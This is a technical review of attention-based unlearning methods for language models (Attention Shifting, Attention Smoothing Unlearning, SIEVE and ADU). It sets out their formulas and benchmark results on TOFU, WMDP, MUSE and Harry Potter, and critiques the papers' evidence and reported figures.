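If unlearning leaves a distinctive trace in certain heads, an observer might be able to tell which examples a model was meant to forget. This is a form of membership inference, which tries to work out whether an example was in a particular dataset. Munis, Sabato and colleagues attempted it in *MALTO at SVELA*, for a 2026 competition that involved labelling each example as forgotten, retained or never seen. They used Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that had learned facts about invented people and then unlearned some of them.

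They used gradients to select five heads per layer for each label. They then measured how widely each selected head spread its attention and how much it put on its top token. A small neural network combined these measurements with others from whole layers, changes between layers, and the output probabilities.

The F1 score, which balances missed examples against false alarms, averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 across the three labels. This beat the competition's baseline but is close to chance. Guessing labels at random in the proportions of the training data would score about 0.33 if the test data had the same mix. For forgotten examples alone, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and the same guessing would score about 0.16.

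The head measurements added little to the classifier. In a separate test on people absent from its training data, a classifier using only these measurements scored between 0.19 and 0.27 in the larger model. Removing them sometimes improved the full classifier, though Munis and colleagues found them more useful when the model had to forget single facts rather than everything about a person. The spread and peak of a head's attention also don't reflect its value vectors, so a head's output could change considerably after unlearning without any change in these measurements.

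## Can unlearning work by weakening attention to sensitive words?

Attempts to trace memorised text to particular heads have produced conflicting results, so an unlearning method that targets specific heads may target the wrong ones. Two methods avoid this problem by acting on every head. Attention Shifting trains all heads to attend less to words that carry facts. Attention Smoothing Unlearning spreads a model's attention more evenly across words, then trains a second copy of the model to imitate the result. Both try to suppress the recall of information stored in the model's weights.

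Zare Zade and colleagues abbreviate Attention Smoothing Unlearning as ASU, and *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* uses the same abbreviation for Attention Shifting. An "ASU" score in a later paper could refer to either method.

### How Attention Shifting chooses words

Attention Shifting comes from Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*. It starts by deciding which tokens in a forget-set text are important, and it has two ways of doing so. For the well-formed sentences in TOFU, a part-of-speech tagger picks out nouns, verbs, proper nouns and other content words. For messier text, the method masks one token at a time and measures how much less certain the model's prediction becomes:

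$$I(t_i)=H\big(P(y\mid x_{-i})\big)-H\big(P(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $x_{-i}$ is the text with token $i$ masked. If masking a surname raises the entropy from 1 to 3, the surname scores 2. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would give the most useful tokens negative scores and contradicts its own description.)

The method then suppresses the top 60% of tokens in each text, so most of a sentence counts as "sensitive words". Tan and colleagues also tried 40% and 80%. With 40%, accuracy on the forgotten facts fell by 71.2%, and about a quarter of the answers were plausible but made up. With 60%, accuracy fell by 94.6% and the made-up answers disappeared. Raising the proportion to 80% added little forgetting but increased the loss of other knowledge from 4.1% to 9.7%.

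### The rescaled target

For each row of each head's attention map, the method calculates what the weights should become:

$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\gamma m_j)}{\sum_{k}a_{ik}\,(1-\gamma m_k)}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the original weight, $m_j$ is 1 for an important token and 0 for any other, and $\gamma$ is the suppression strength, which is 0.99 in the main experiments.

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first token is important. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.01 gives 0.005, so the weights now add up to 0.505. Dividing each weight by this total gives about 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40, so the head should give almost no weight to the first token and nearly twice as much as before to the others.

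The freed attention goes to the remaining tokens in proportion to their original weights, so an attention sink can receive most of it. If the weights were 0.5 on a name, 0.4 on a sink and 0.1 on "the", the target weights would be about 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. A head that followed this target might write very little to the residual stream. If every token in a row is important, the rescaling cancels out and the target equals the original row.

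Training pulls every head in every layer towards its target. The suppression loss is the sum of the KL divergences (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between current and target attention:

$$L_{\text{sup}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\Big[\sum_{l,h}\mathrm{KL}\big(A_{l,h}\,\|\,\hat A_{l,h}\big)\Big]$$

For the first example, the divergence starts at about 1.62 and reaches zero when the head matches the target. On the retain set, a reinforcement loss instead pulls the model towards a target with slightly more attention on important tokens. The full objective weights the two losses by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Early on, their gradients partly opposed each other, and adjusting $\alpha$ during training preserved neighbouring knowledge better than any fixed value tested (ROUGE-L of 0.74, against 0.62 to 0.66).

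Neither loss measures the model's answer. A model could match the attention targets and still name the right birthplace if the information came through a word the tagger missed.

Tan and colleagues freeze the original weights and train small adapters placed after the query and key projections, though they also tried other placements. They use adapters because changing the attention maps directly would take memory that grows with the square of the text's length. For Llama-2-7B, the adapters have 16.8 million parameters. The value and output projections don't change, so any facts they hold would remain.

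### Results on invented authors

In the main TOFU experiment, Llama-2-7B had to forget five invented authors, covered by 100 questions. The comparison includes two methods that act on the output scores. ULD subtracts the logits of a small assistant model trained on the forget set, and IHL lowers the unwanted token's probability while raising that of an alternative.

| Method | ROUGE-L, forgotten authors (lower is better) | Accuracy, neighbouring authors | General accuracy | Forget Quality |
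|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Shifting | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| IHL with retain loss | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| ULD | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The retain loss in these rows is the ordinary next-token loss. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.70 on neighbouring authors and 0.83 on general knowledge. Attention Shifting forgot about as much as gradient ascent by this measure, and general accuracy fell by only 0.03. Accuracy on neighbouring authors rose by 0.06, perhaps because of the reinforcement loss. The paper elsewhere reports 0.71 for neighbouring authors in what appears to be the same setting, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods don't mean much. With ten authors to forget, ROUGE-L was 0.01 and general accuracy was 0.79.

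The model trained with Attention Shifting answered "Nobody knows" when asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born. The ULD model answered London, and the original answer was Brussels. GPT-4 judged that the Attention Shifting answers contained no facts the model was meant to forget and no invented ones. But "Nobody knows" is a false statement about the world, not an admission that the model doesn't know. Other answers were just "blank." or "nobody." The same word fills the output of the gradient ascent and NPO models, so it may be a side effect of the experimental setup. Nothing in the Attention Shifting losses teaches a model to refuse.

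One pair of examples suggests that the suppression can depend on context. The model gave garbled text when asked about Jaime Vasquez's birth, but correctly described the author's literary workshops. The name is important in both questions, so the model hadn't stopped attending to it everywhere.

A strength setting of 0.2 would lower the first weight in the worked example only from 0.50 to 0.44, yet it cut ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors by 69.3%. At that setting, 62% of the answers were invented. The rate was still 48% at 0.8 and reached zero only at 0.99. Tan and colleagues suggest that small changes in early layers grow as they pass through the network. If so, the amount of attention a word loses is a poor guide to how much the model forgets.

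### Does the low Forget Quality matter?

Attention Shifting scores 0.17 on Forget Quality, the second-lowest in the full comparison. Tan and colleagues discount this score because the reference model, retrained without the forgotten authors, will guess at an answer. They consider a refusal or silence better than a confident guess when the information is private.

That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the score. Forget Quality is calculated from Truth Ratios, not from the text the model generates. A model that tends to refuse gives both true and false answers lower probability, which needn't change the ratio between them. The low score means the ratios differ from the retrained model's, either because the true answer is still too likely relative to the false ones or because it is now too unlikely. Tan and colleagues take the difference as evidence that no target knowledge is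 left in the output, but a model that still favoured the true answer would also produce a difference.

Their second argument is better. They measured how often the forgotten tokens were missing from the model's five most likely predictions. The rate was 0.97 for Attention Shifting and 0.47 for ULD, so with ULD the right token is often still near the top, despite its much higher Forget Quality. But a retrained model would also place some right tokens in its top five by guessing, and without its rate we can't tell whether 0.97 is too high.

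The gap may be modest. With 100 questions, a p-value of 0.17 means the two cumulative distributions differ by at most about 0.16, compared with about 0.08 for ULD's p-value of 0.89. The difference between the Attention Shifting model and the retrained one wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

### Noisy text and hazardous knowledge

Attention Shifting did less well on the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a collection of web text that models have memorised, including code, web addresses and emails. Its largest accuracy advantage over other methods was 10%, compared with 15% on TOFU. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and trained each until an attacker would have little chance of extracting the passages. They attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of finding important tokens in text with so little grammar.

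This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two benchmarks also differ in how the models learned the text. GPT-Neo memorised the web passages during pretraining, while Llama-2-7B learned about the invented authors during fine-tuning. A further experiment can't separate the two explanations either, because its biomedical answers were both well written and recently learned. In that experiment, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model forgot a tenth of the answers almost completely, with ROUGE-L down 98.3% and hardly any loss elsewhere.

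*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, which proposes a competing method, tested Attention Shifting on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 34.5% on WMDP's biology questions and from 45.4% to 33.2% on its cyberattack questions, while MMLU fell from 68.2% to 58.6%. Qwen3-14B lost less general knowledge (75.2% to 69.9% on MMLU) for a similar amount of forgetting. The paper argues that because Attention Shifting selects tokens rather than particular routes between them, it can weaken attention to a name in harmless contexts too. The MMLU losses are consistent with this but could have other causes.

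### Flattening attention with a higher temperature

Attention Smoothing Unlearning doesn't need a list of important words. It divides every match score by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}(\tau)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this is ordinary attention, and scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 1, 0 and 0, and the weights become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the head still attends most to the first token, but less strongly. At extremely high temperatures, the head would weight every token it can attend to almost equally.

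Zare Zade and colleagues apply the higher temperature to every head in a frozen copy of the model, which they name the forget-teacher. The model they are changing, the student, keeps its ordinary temperature and learns to give the teacher's next-token probabilities on the forget set:

$$L_F=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\big)\Big]$$

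$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a minimum, which it reaches when the student matches the teacher. An ordinary retain loss protects other knowledge.

The temperature has to be high enough to disrupt facts but low enough to keep the text readable. Above 4, the teacher almost always produced gibberish. Zare Zade and colleagues used 2.3 for all TOFU tests, and the results changed little between 2.0 and 2.8.

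### Why facts suffer more than grammar

A test of what smoothing damages used GPT-4o to mark the words in TOFU answers that carry the requested fact. The marking leaves out the author's name unless the question asks for it, which helps separate parametric recall from copying a name out of the question. As the temperature rose, the teacher's prediction error grew much faster on these factual tokens than on function words such as "is" and "the".

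They argue that the model can predict function words with blurred attention because these words are extremely common in training and depend on a broad mix of earlier tokens. A particular fact is rare, and recalling it requires attention to a few specific tokens. They also offer a proof that some temperature removes facts while preserving fluency. But the proof holds only if the model loses facts at a lower temperature than it loses grammar, which is what the experiment had already found.

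Smoothing attention in one layer at a time did the most damage in layers 3 to 8. A teacher with smoothing only in layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well as the full version. Zare Zade and colleagues connect this with earlier work that places factual knowledge in the lower layers. But the experiment shows where the model depends on precise attention, which isn't necessarily where it stores facts. As in the zeroing tests on Qwen models, the damage could come from a failure to combine the parts of a name. Smoothing the late heads that extract answers may do less damage because other heads can compensate.

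### What the student learns

Smoothing the teacher's attention determines which predictions the student should copy, but not which of the student's weights change. The student could learn to match those predictions by changing its feed-forward blocks while its own attention stays sharp.

In the WMDP experiments, Zare Zade and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's activations at layer 7 and updated only the feed-forward blocks of layers 5 to 7, so no attention projection changed. The method still reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.3% to 32.1% on biology and from 44.8% to 31.7% on cyberattacks, while MMLU fell one point to 57.5%. RMU, which uses a random direction as its target, had almost the same effect. On Mistral-7B, the two methods' results were also within three points of each other on every test. For hazardous knowledge, a target made by smoothing attention had no clear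 advantage over a random one.

The TOFU results are stronger. In a test of forgetting 20 authors, smoothing raised Llama-2-7B's Forget Efficacy from 3.19 to 78.72 and lowered its Model Utility only from 75.85 to 73.82. The competing method with the highest utility (74.24), which trains refusals while protecting other answers, had a Forget Efficacy of only 61.27. NPO's Forget Efficacy was nearly as high as smoothing's, at 73.04, but its utility dropped to 56.58.

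The two methods have very different standards for a good answer. When asked for an author born in Astana on a given date, the smoothed student gave a fluent but wrong answer, "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch". For Zare Zade and colleagues, who want coherent answers without the forgotten fact, this is a success, but Tan and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. A retrained model would probably also guess, so the invented name is closer to the usual ideal, but it could mislead someone who relies on it. Adding refusal training to smoothing raised Forget Efficacy to 86.94 and utility to 75.60, so smoothing doesn't have to produce invented answers.

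MUSE shows a difference between memorised wording and memorised facts. These are the scores for the version that keeps retain-set predictions close to the original model's:

| Test | Before | After smoothing | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: verbatim text | 57.9 | 8.8 | 20.2 |
| News: facts to forget | 64.4 | 46.8 | 32.8 |
| News: facts to keep | 55.5 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| News: privacy leakage | −99.8 | 59.6 | 0 |
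| Books: verbatim text | 99.7 | 5.3 | 14.4 |
| Books: facts to forget | 47.1 | 28.6 | 30.3 |
| Books: facts to keep | 69.1 | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Books: privacy leakage | −57.3 | −51.0 | 0 |

On both collections, the student reproduced less of the original wording than a model retrained without that text. On factual questions about the news collection, it moved only a little over halfway to the retrained model's score. Privacy scores were poor for both collections. On books, an attacker could still recognise the forgotten passages almost as easily as before, and on news, the score far overshot its target of zero.

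Zare Zade and colleagues also removed facts about real people that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned in pretraining. Forget Efficacy rose from 36.8 to 79.6, and utility on comparable people fell from 61.4 to 55.8. This loss was larger than with invented authors, but most other methods that produced as much forgetting eliminated nearly all utility.

### Suppressing the values instead

Both methods target attention weights, but an edge whose value is zero contributes nothing, however much attention it receives. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may learn to connect a face with a name, an address or a medical condition that the picture doesn't show. Recalling these facts when shown the face is parametric recall.

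SIEVE trains adapters on all value projections in the language part of the model, using four losses. On forget-set examples, one loss pushes the values in every layer towards zero and another makes the unwanted answer less likely. On retain-set examples, a third loss keeps the values close to those of the original model and a fourth trains the model to give the correct answer.

The two sets can contain the same picture, for example when the model has to forget a person's date of birth but remember their hobby. If the image comes before the question, as is common, the values at the image's positions can't depend on the question. One loss then pushes those values towards zero while another holds them in place, so any selectivity has to come from later positions, where the model has begun to process the question.

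Goh and colleagues tested this on invented profiles. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions with an image fell from 69.7% to 20.1% for forgotten attributes and from 43.8% to 39.2% for retained ones. But when they reworded the questions and altered the images, accuracy on forgotten attributes fell only from 50.2% to 44.4%, so the forgetting was mostly limited to the original prompts. On reworded questions without an image, accuracy fell further, from 43.4% to 25.5%.

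Pushing the values towards zero did little by itself. Accuracy on forgotten attributes stayed at 64.4% without the loss on the unwanted answer, and was 57.4% without the loss that pushes values towards zero. Using both losses brought it down to 20.1%. Removing the loss that preserves values lowered it further, to 15.3%, but accuracy on retained information fell to 18.5%.

Goh and colleagues also tried suppressing keys instead of values, which changes where heads attend but leaves the content in place. Multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten attributes was almost the same as with value suppression, at 21.1%. The two versions differed most on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained attributes, where accuracy was 27.9% after value suppression and 5.5% after key suppression. Key suppression also gave lower fill-in-the-blank accuracy on forgotten attributes (9.1% against 15.6%), so part of the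 difference may come from how strongly each version suppressed. After value suppression, the attention maps in the last two layers looked much the same as before, so a model can stop giving an answer while its heads attend to nearly the same places.

The balance between forgetting and retention was worse in a larger model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Multiple-choice accuracy with images fell from 62.8% to 31.5% on forgotten attributes, but also from 55.4% to 31.0% on retained ones, even though written answers about retained attributes barely changed.

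## Can unlearning be confined to selected paths in global heads?

Because Attention Shifting targets words, it can weaken attention to a name even where the name is harmless. To avoid this, *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* proposes weakening only the attention edges that carry the sensitive information. Its method, Attention Decoupling Unlearning (ADU), first selects a set of edges in the global heads, then trains adapters to reduce attention on them.

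ADU aims to suppress parametric recall. However, the edges it selects connect one part of the model's answer to an earlier part, so they carry out in-context retrieval from text the model has already written. The main question about ADU is whether weakening such edges can stop the model from recalling the fact at all.

### Choosing the paths

ADU first sorts the original model's heads by mean backward distance on held-out text. It uses the same 30% cutoffs as Li and colleagues, so its global group can include heads that mostly attend to a sink. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main test model, the local and global groups each contain about 307 of the 1,024 heads.

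The next step is to find preplan positions in each forget-set answer. Li and colleagues looked for peaks in WAAD, their measure of how far back the local heads look. ADU uses sudden changes in WAAD instead:

$$\Delta_i=|\text{WAAD}_i-\text{WAAD}_{i-1}|$$

A position qualifies if its change is among the largest 40% in the text and its WAAD is above a threshold. Suppose five consecutive tokens have WAADs of 2, 2, 7, 3 and 2. From the second token on, the changes are 0, 5, 4 and 1, so the third and fourth tokens have the largest changes. A threshold of 5 would exclude the fourth token, where attention is returning to nearby text rather than jumping back.

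Anchor tokens must be among the 40% of answer tokens that receive the most attention from later positions through the global heads, and they must also be on a list of sensitive positions derived from the forget-set answer. So ADU still depends on knowing which words are sensitive, as Attention Shifting does.

A path is an edge, in any global head, from a preplan position to an earlier anchor. An answer with 20 preplan positions and 10 anchors has 200 possible pairs. If the anchor comes first in half of them, ADU selects 100 pairs. In a 100-token answer, that is about 2% of the 4,950 pairs of positions. ADU selects the same pairs in all 307 global heads, whether or not a particular head attends to those anchors, for a total of 30,700 edges.

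Li and colleagues' findings support this choice only indirectly. In their pattern, the anchor comes at or soon after the preplan position, whereas ADU is based on the assumption that preplan positions retrieve sensitive information from earlier anchors. An anchor's score is an average over many later positions, so a high score doesn't show that preplan positions in particular depend on that anchor. Li and colleagues' evidence also comes mainly from maths problems, not from the recall of sensitive facts.

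### The first sensitive word

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where was Evelyn Desmet born?" and the answer "Brussels, Belgium". Every path starts and ends in the answer, and nothing in the answer comes before "Brussels", so the forget loss does not act directly on the model's prediction of that word. It can only weaken edges from later positions back to "Brussels", and the model has already named the city by the time it reaches those positions.

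A longer answer gives the method more edges to target. If the model writes "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels", then "in" could be a preplan position and "Desmet" an anchor. Geva and colleagues describe edges like the one from "in" to "Desmet" as extracting a stored fact. But the name also appears in the question, and if a head moves its attention to that earlier mention, the loss falls while the head copies much the same information. The heads that extract the fact could also be local, because "in" comes so soon after "Desmet", and ADU tries to preserve the attention of local heads.

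Models trained with ADU stop giving most of the answers, so the adapters must affect the first sensitive word somehow. Perhaps they learn to weaken attention to sensitive names in general, including names in the question. That would explain why the method works, but would also make it less specific than its description suggests. Measuring the probability of the first sensitive word separately from the later ones would help settle this.

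### What the adapters learn

The forget loss is the average attention weight on the selected paths, which the paper calls pathway mass:

$$\text{PM}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal P}a_e$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of paths in a text and $a_e$ is the attention weight on path $e$. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a minimum, at zero. Training mostly acts on paths that already get a lot of attention, because a small change in a match score changes the attention weight at a rate of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 for a weight of 0.6 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01.

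Two more losses limit the damage. $L_{\text{lm}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. $L_{\text{loc}}$ keeps the local heads' attention close to the original model's on both forget-set and retain-set text. The full objective is

$$L=\alpha\,L_F+(1-\alpha)(L_{\text{lm}}+L_{\text{loc}})$$

where $L_F$ is the forget loss and $\alpha$ is 0.3 in the main experiments.

In ADU, the researchers freeze the original weights and train low-rank adapters on the query, key, value and output projections of every layer that contains a selected global head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 307 global heads, so almost every layer gets adapters unless those heads cluster in a few layers. ADU confines the forget loss to selected paths, but a standard adapter affects every head in its layer, so the weight changes are not confined to those paths.

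After training, the adapters act on every text. The list of paths is no longer used, and nothing in the model checks whether an edge is sensitive. If the model forgets a name in one context and handles it normally in another, it has learned to do so from the forget and retain examples. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) argue for choosing the intervention when a query arrives instead. They freeze the base model and use gates to suppress particular neurons, training only about 0.01% as many parameters as the base model has. On TOFU, a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one trained without the forget set.

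ADU's forget loss also leaves out the values, whereas Goh and colleagues push them towards zero in SIEVE. A related method removes concepts from an image generator by redirecting attention. Goh and colleagues point out that an attacker who supplies the right attention map may be able to bypass the redirection and recover the suppressed content.

### What the theory guarantees

The paper proves two results about the selected paths. The first limits the size of what they contribute. If no path's transformed value is longer than $B$, then

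$$\text{average length of the contributions}\;\le\;B\cdot\text{PM}$$

If $B$ is 4 and pathway mass falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.04. But training also changes the value and output projections, and the forget loss doesn't stop the transformed values from growing. If they became ten times as long, the limit would be back at 0.4.

The second result connects attention to the answer. It describes a head's output at one position as a mixture of two averages:

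$$o=p\,\mu_{\text{anchors}}+(1-p)\,\mu_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attention on the anchors, and each $\mu$ is the average content the head would copy from one group of tokens. Suppose $p$ falls by $\delta$ while both averages stay the same. If each unit of attention to the anchors always raises the sensitive answer's score by at least $\kappa$, the score falls by at least the sum of $\kappa\delta$ over all affected heads and positions. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\delta=0.2$ at 20 head-position pairs, it falls by at least 2.

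This proof assumes that attention to the anchors always helps the model give the sensitive answer, which is the claim that most needs evidence. It also assumes that the two averages stay fixed, although the adapters can change both. A companion bound limits the effect on retained behavior, but this limit also grows in proportion to $\delta$, so it allows more damage when suppression is stronger.

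### Results on hazardous knowledge

The WMDP comparison includes ALU, which uses prompts without changing the weights, and ALTER, an earlier method with the same lead author as ADU. *ALTER* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains one low-rank matrix shared by all topics and separate matrices for the topics to forget. It trains the shared matrix on tokens that the model predicts with little confidence, mostly connecting words, and the separate matrices on more predictable, fact-heavy tokens.

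These are accuracies in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cyberattacks (lower is better) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.86 | 45.37 | 68.16 | 67.83 |
| ADU | 27.32 | 27.97 | 62.84 | 58.82 |
| ALU | 31.87 | 29.94 | 63.78 | 58.65 |
| ALTER | 29.69 | 30.77 | 60.10 | 57.60 |
| Attention Shifting | 34.49 | 33.17 | 58.58 | 57.24 |
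| RMU | 39.55 | 31.75 | 53.43 | 52.64 |

ADU removed about 95% of the model's above-chance accuracy on biology and 85% on cyberattacks. It also lowered the model's scores by 5.3 points on MMLU and 9.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K score fell even though grade-school maths has nothing to do with the forget set.

The pattern was similar in Qwen3-14B. Biology accuracy fell from 76.07% to 29.40% and cyberattack accuracy from 50.98% to 29.12%. MMLU fell from 75.18% to 70.91%, slightly below ALTER's 71.55%, and GSM8K fell from 79.25% to 73.28%, the highest score among the unlearning methods.

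It is unclear how well the competing methods would have done with other settings. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by 14.7 points here, but in the experiments by Chen and colleagues the drop ranged from less than one point on Zephyr-7B to 22 points on Llama3-8B. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also tested NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Forgetting That Sticks*. It cut biology accuracy from 76.3% to 44.3% and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 4 points. In the ADU comparison, a variant of NPO left biology accuracy at 56.38% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 15.8 points. The starting scores and the variants differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the setup matters a lot.

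Chen and colleagues released code for ALTER, but *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* does not link to any code. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated its results.

### Invented authors and Harry Potter

On TOFU, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 20 invented authors. ROUGE-L on the forgotten answers was 0.11, the lowest of the eight methods tested. Accuracy was 70.8% on neighbouring authors and 72.3% on general knowledge, compared with 69.6% and 71.0% for Attention Shifting. The comparison omits the model's scores before unlearning, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much knowledge the model lost with each.

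ADU also had the highest Forget Quality, at 0.93. The paper reports this as "93%", but the score is a p-value, not a percentage of knowledge forgotten. All eight methods scored at least 0.54, so none differed significantly from a retrained model on this test at the usual 5% threshold.

Attention Shifting scores 0.87 in this comparison, which is puzzling because Tan and colleagues reported 0.17 for their own method when removing 5 authors from Llama-2-7B. They used 100 questions, and the difference in Truth Ratios that gives 0.17 with 100 questions would give about 0.0001 with the 400 used here. A score of 0.87 with 400 questions requires a difference only about a quarter as large. The base model or the training settings could explain this, or the two papers may calculate the score differently. The discrepancy favors Attention Shifting rather than ADU, but it makes ADU's lead of 0.06 hard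 to interpret.

The Harry Potter test measures verbatim recall. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the book and then trained it to forget the text. Chen and colleagues ran a very similar test on the same base model, giving the model 200-token openings to continue. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with the original text, and GPT-4o rates fluency from 1 to 5:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | MMLU | Fluency |
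|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.80 | 85.14 | 46.33 | 3.63 |
| ADU | 4.78 | 9.49 | 45.64 | 3.29 |
| ALTER, in the ADU comparison | 6.96 | 10.40 | 43.84 | 2.32 |
| ALTER, according to Chen and colleagues | 4.7 | 9.6 | 44.6 | 3.3 |
| ALTER without token selection, according to Chen and colleagues | 5.9 | 10.4 | 43.8 | 2.3 |
| Never trained on the book, according to Chen and colleagues | 1.9 | 9.8 | 47.8 | 2.8 |

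ADU greatly reduced the overlap and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. Its ROUGE-L is close to that of a model never trained on the book, but its BLEU is still higher.

ADU's advantage over ALTER mostly disappears when the comparison uses the scores reported in ALTER's own paper. The two methods then have almost identical overlap and fluency, and ADU leads by one point on MMLU. Three of the four ALTER scores in the ADU paper match those of the simplified version of ALTER without token selection, which suggests that the ADU paper may have used results from the wrong version.

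### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed or replaced parts of ADU one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The WMDP column averages biology and cyberattacks:

| Version | WMDP average (lower is better) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.62 | 68.16 | 67.83 |
| Full ADU | 27.65 | 62.84 | 58.82 |
| No pathway loss | 47.79 | 63.22 | 58.44 |
| No retain loss | 25.68 | 56.32 | 52.10 |
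| Random heads | 34.79 | 59.26 | 55.28 |
| No filter for sensitive anchors | 26.19 | 58.40 | 54.32 |
| No preplan selection | 32.38 | 60.05 | 55.99 |

ADU without the pathway loss still lost 4.9 points on MMLU, compared with 5.3 for full ADU, and did slightly worse than full ADU on GSM8K. The training meant to protect the model's general abilities therefore seems to account for most of their decline, possibly because further next-token training disturbs a model that has already been through instruction training.

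Suppressing the paths still does damage. Without the retain loss, MMLU fell by 11.8 points and GSM8K by 15.7. The retain loss evidently repairs much of this damage while causing some of its own, so the total damage isn't the sum of what each does alone.

Without the pathway loss, training still lowered the WMDP average by 10.8 points, about 35% of the full method's drop, although no part of that training directly targeted hazardous knowledge. Adding the pathway loss lowered the average by another 20.1 points.

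With random heads, ADU achieved 77% of the total drop in the WMDP average that it did with the chosen heads. The average was 13.0 points lower than without the pathway loss, about 65% of the improvement from the chosen heads. Choosing the heads clearly helps, since random heads led to less forgetting and a 3.6-point larger loss on MMLU. But much of the effect doesn't depend on having exactly the right heads.

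A random set is also an imperfect comparison. If the researchers drew 30% of all heads at random, the set would include about 92 of the 307 global heads. Comparing with only local heads, or only heads from the middle of the ranking, would show more clearly whether long-range attention matters.

Sadhu and colleagues got a similar result with feed-forward blocks. Their method traces which connections in the model contribute to hazardous biology answers, then retrains only the ten feed-forward blocks with the strongest incoming connections. This lowered biology accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%. Retraining the same number of randomly selected blocks lowered it to 50.0%, which is 79% of the drop achieved with the chosen blocks, but MMLU was about 10 points lower than with the chosen blocks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes another study in which random regions of a model worked as well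 as selected ones. In these experiments, selection seems to help more with preserving other abilities than with forgetting.

The filter for sensitive anchors fits this pattern. Without it, ADU forgot about as much (the 1.5-point difference is within sampling error) but lost another 4.4 points on MMLU, presumably because it also weakened attention to harmless anchors. Much of ADU's selectivity may therefore come from the list of sensitive words rather than from the attention patterns.

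Preplan selection had a moderate effect. Without it, the WMDP average was 4.7 points higher and MMLU was 2.8 points lower. These results support choosing positions where local attention changes suddenly, although most of the forgetting remained without this step.

### Exchanging paths between the two models

The most direct test of the selected paths swaps their contributions between the original and unlearned models. For each path, the researchers took the attention weight times the value, before the output projection, from one model, inserted it into the other, and recomputed everything after it. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random edges.

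| Model and intervention | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.62 | 68.16 |
| Original, selected contributions suppressed | 36.37 | 67.58 |
| Original, random contributions suppressed | 57.09 | 67.52 |
| Unlearned model | 27.65 | 62.84 |
| Unlearned, selected contributions restored | 47.23 | 63.37 |
| Unlearned, random contributions restored | 28.82 | 61.64 |

Intervening on the selected contributions gives much better evidence of their role than an attention map. Suppressing them in the original model reproduced about 72% of the drop in accuracy, and restoring them in the unlearned model recovered about 63% of the lost accuracy. With random edges, the figures were 5% and 4%.

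After restoration, the model also scored almost exactly the same as the version trained without the pathway loss (47.79 on WMDP and 63.22 on MMLU). This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the pathway loss worked almost entirely through the selected paths and the other training losses caused the rest of the forgetting.

The paper describes suppression inconsistently here. Its discussion describes removing the contributions from the original model, but its equations replace them with the unlearned model's contributions. The two methods would give similar results if ADU had reduced these contributions almost to zero. Otherwise, only replacement shows the effect ADU's own changes to these paths would have.

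Restoring the paths doesn't show where the knowledge is stored. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation from a middle layer reflects everything the source model computed in earlier layers. The paths may therefore only carry a fact that earlier feed-forward blocks had retrieved.

The random control is weaker than it looks because it matches only the number of edges. Anchors are tokens that receive a lot of attention, while most random edges carry very little. At position 100, for example, the average attention weight is 0.01. If the selected edges averaged 0.05, suppressing them would remove five times as much attention as suppressing the same number of average edges. A better control would match the selected edges' total attention weight or the total size of their contributions.

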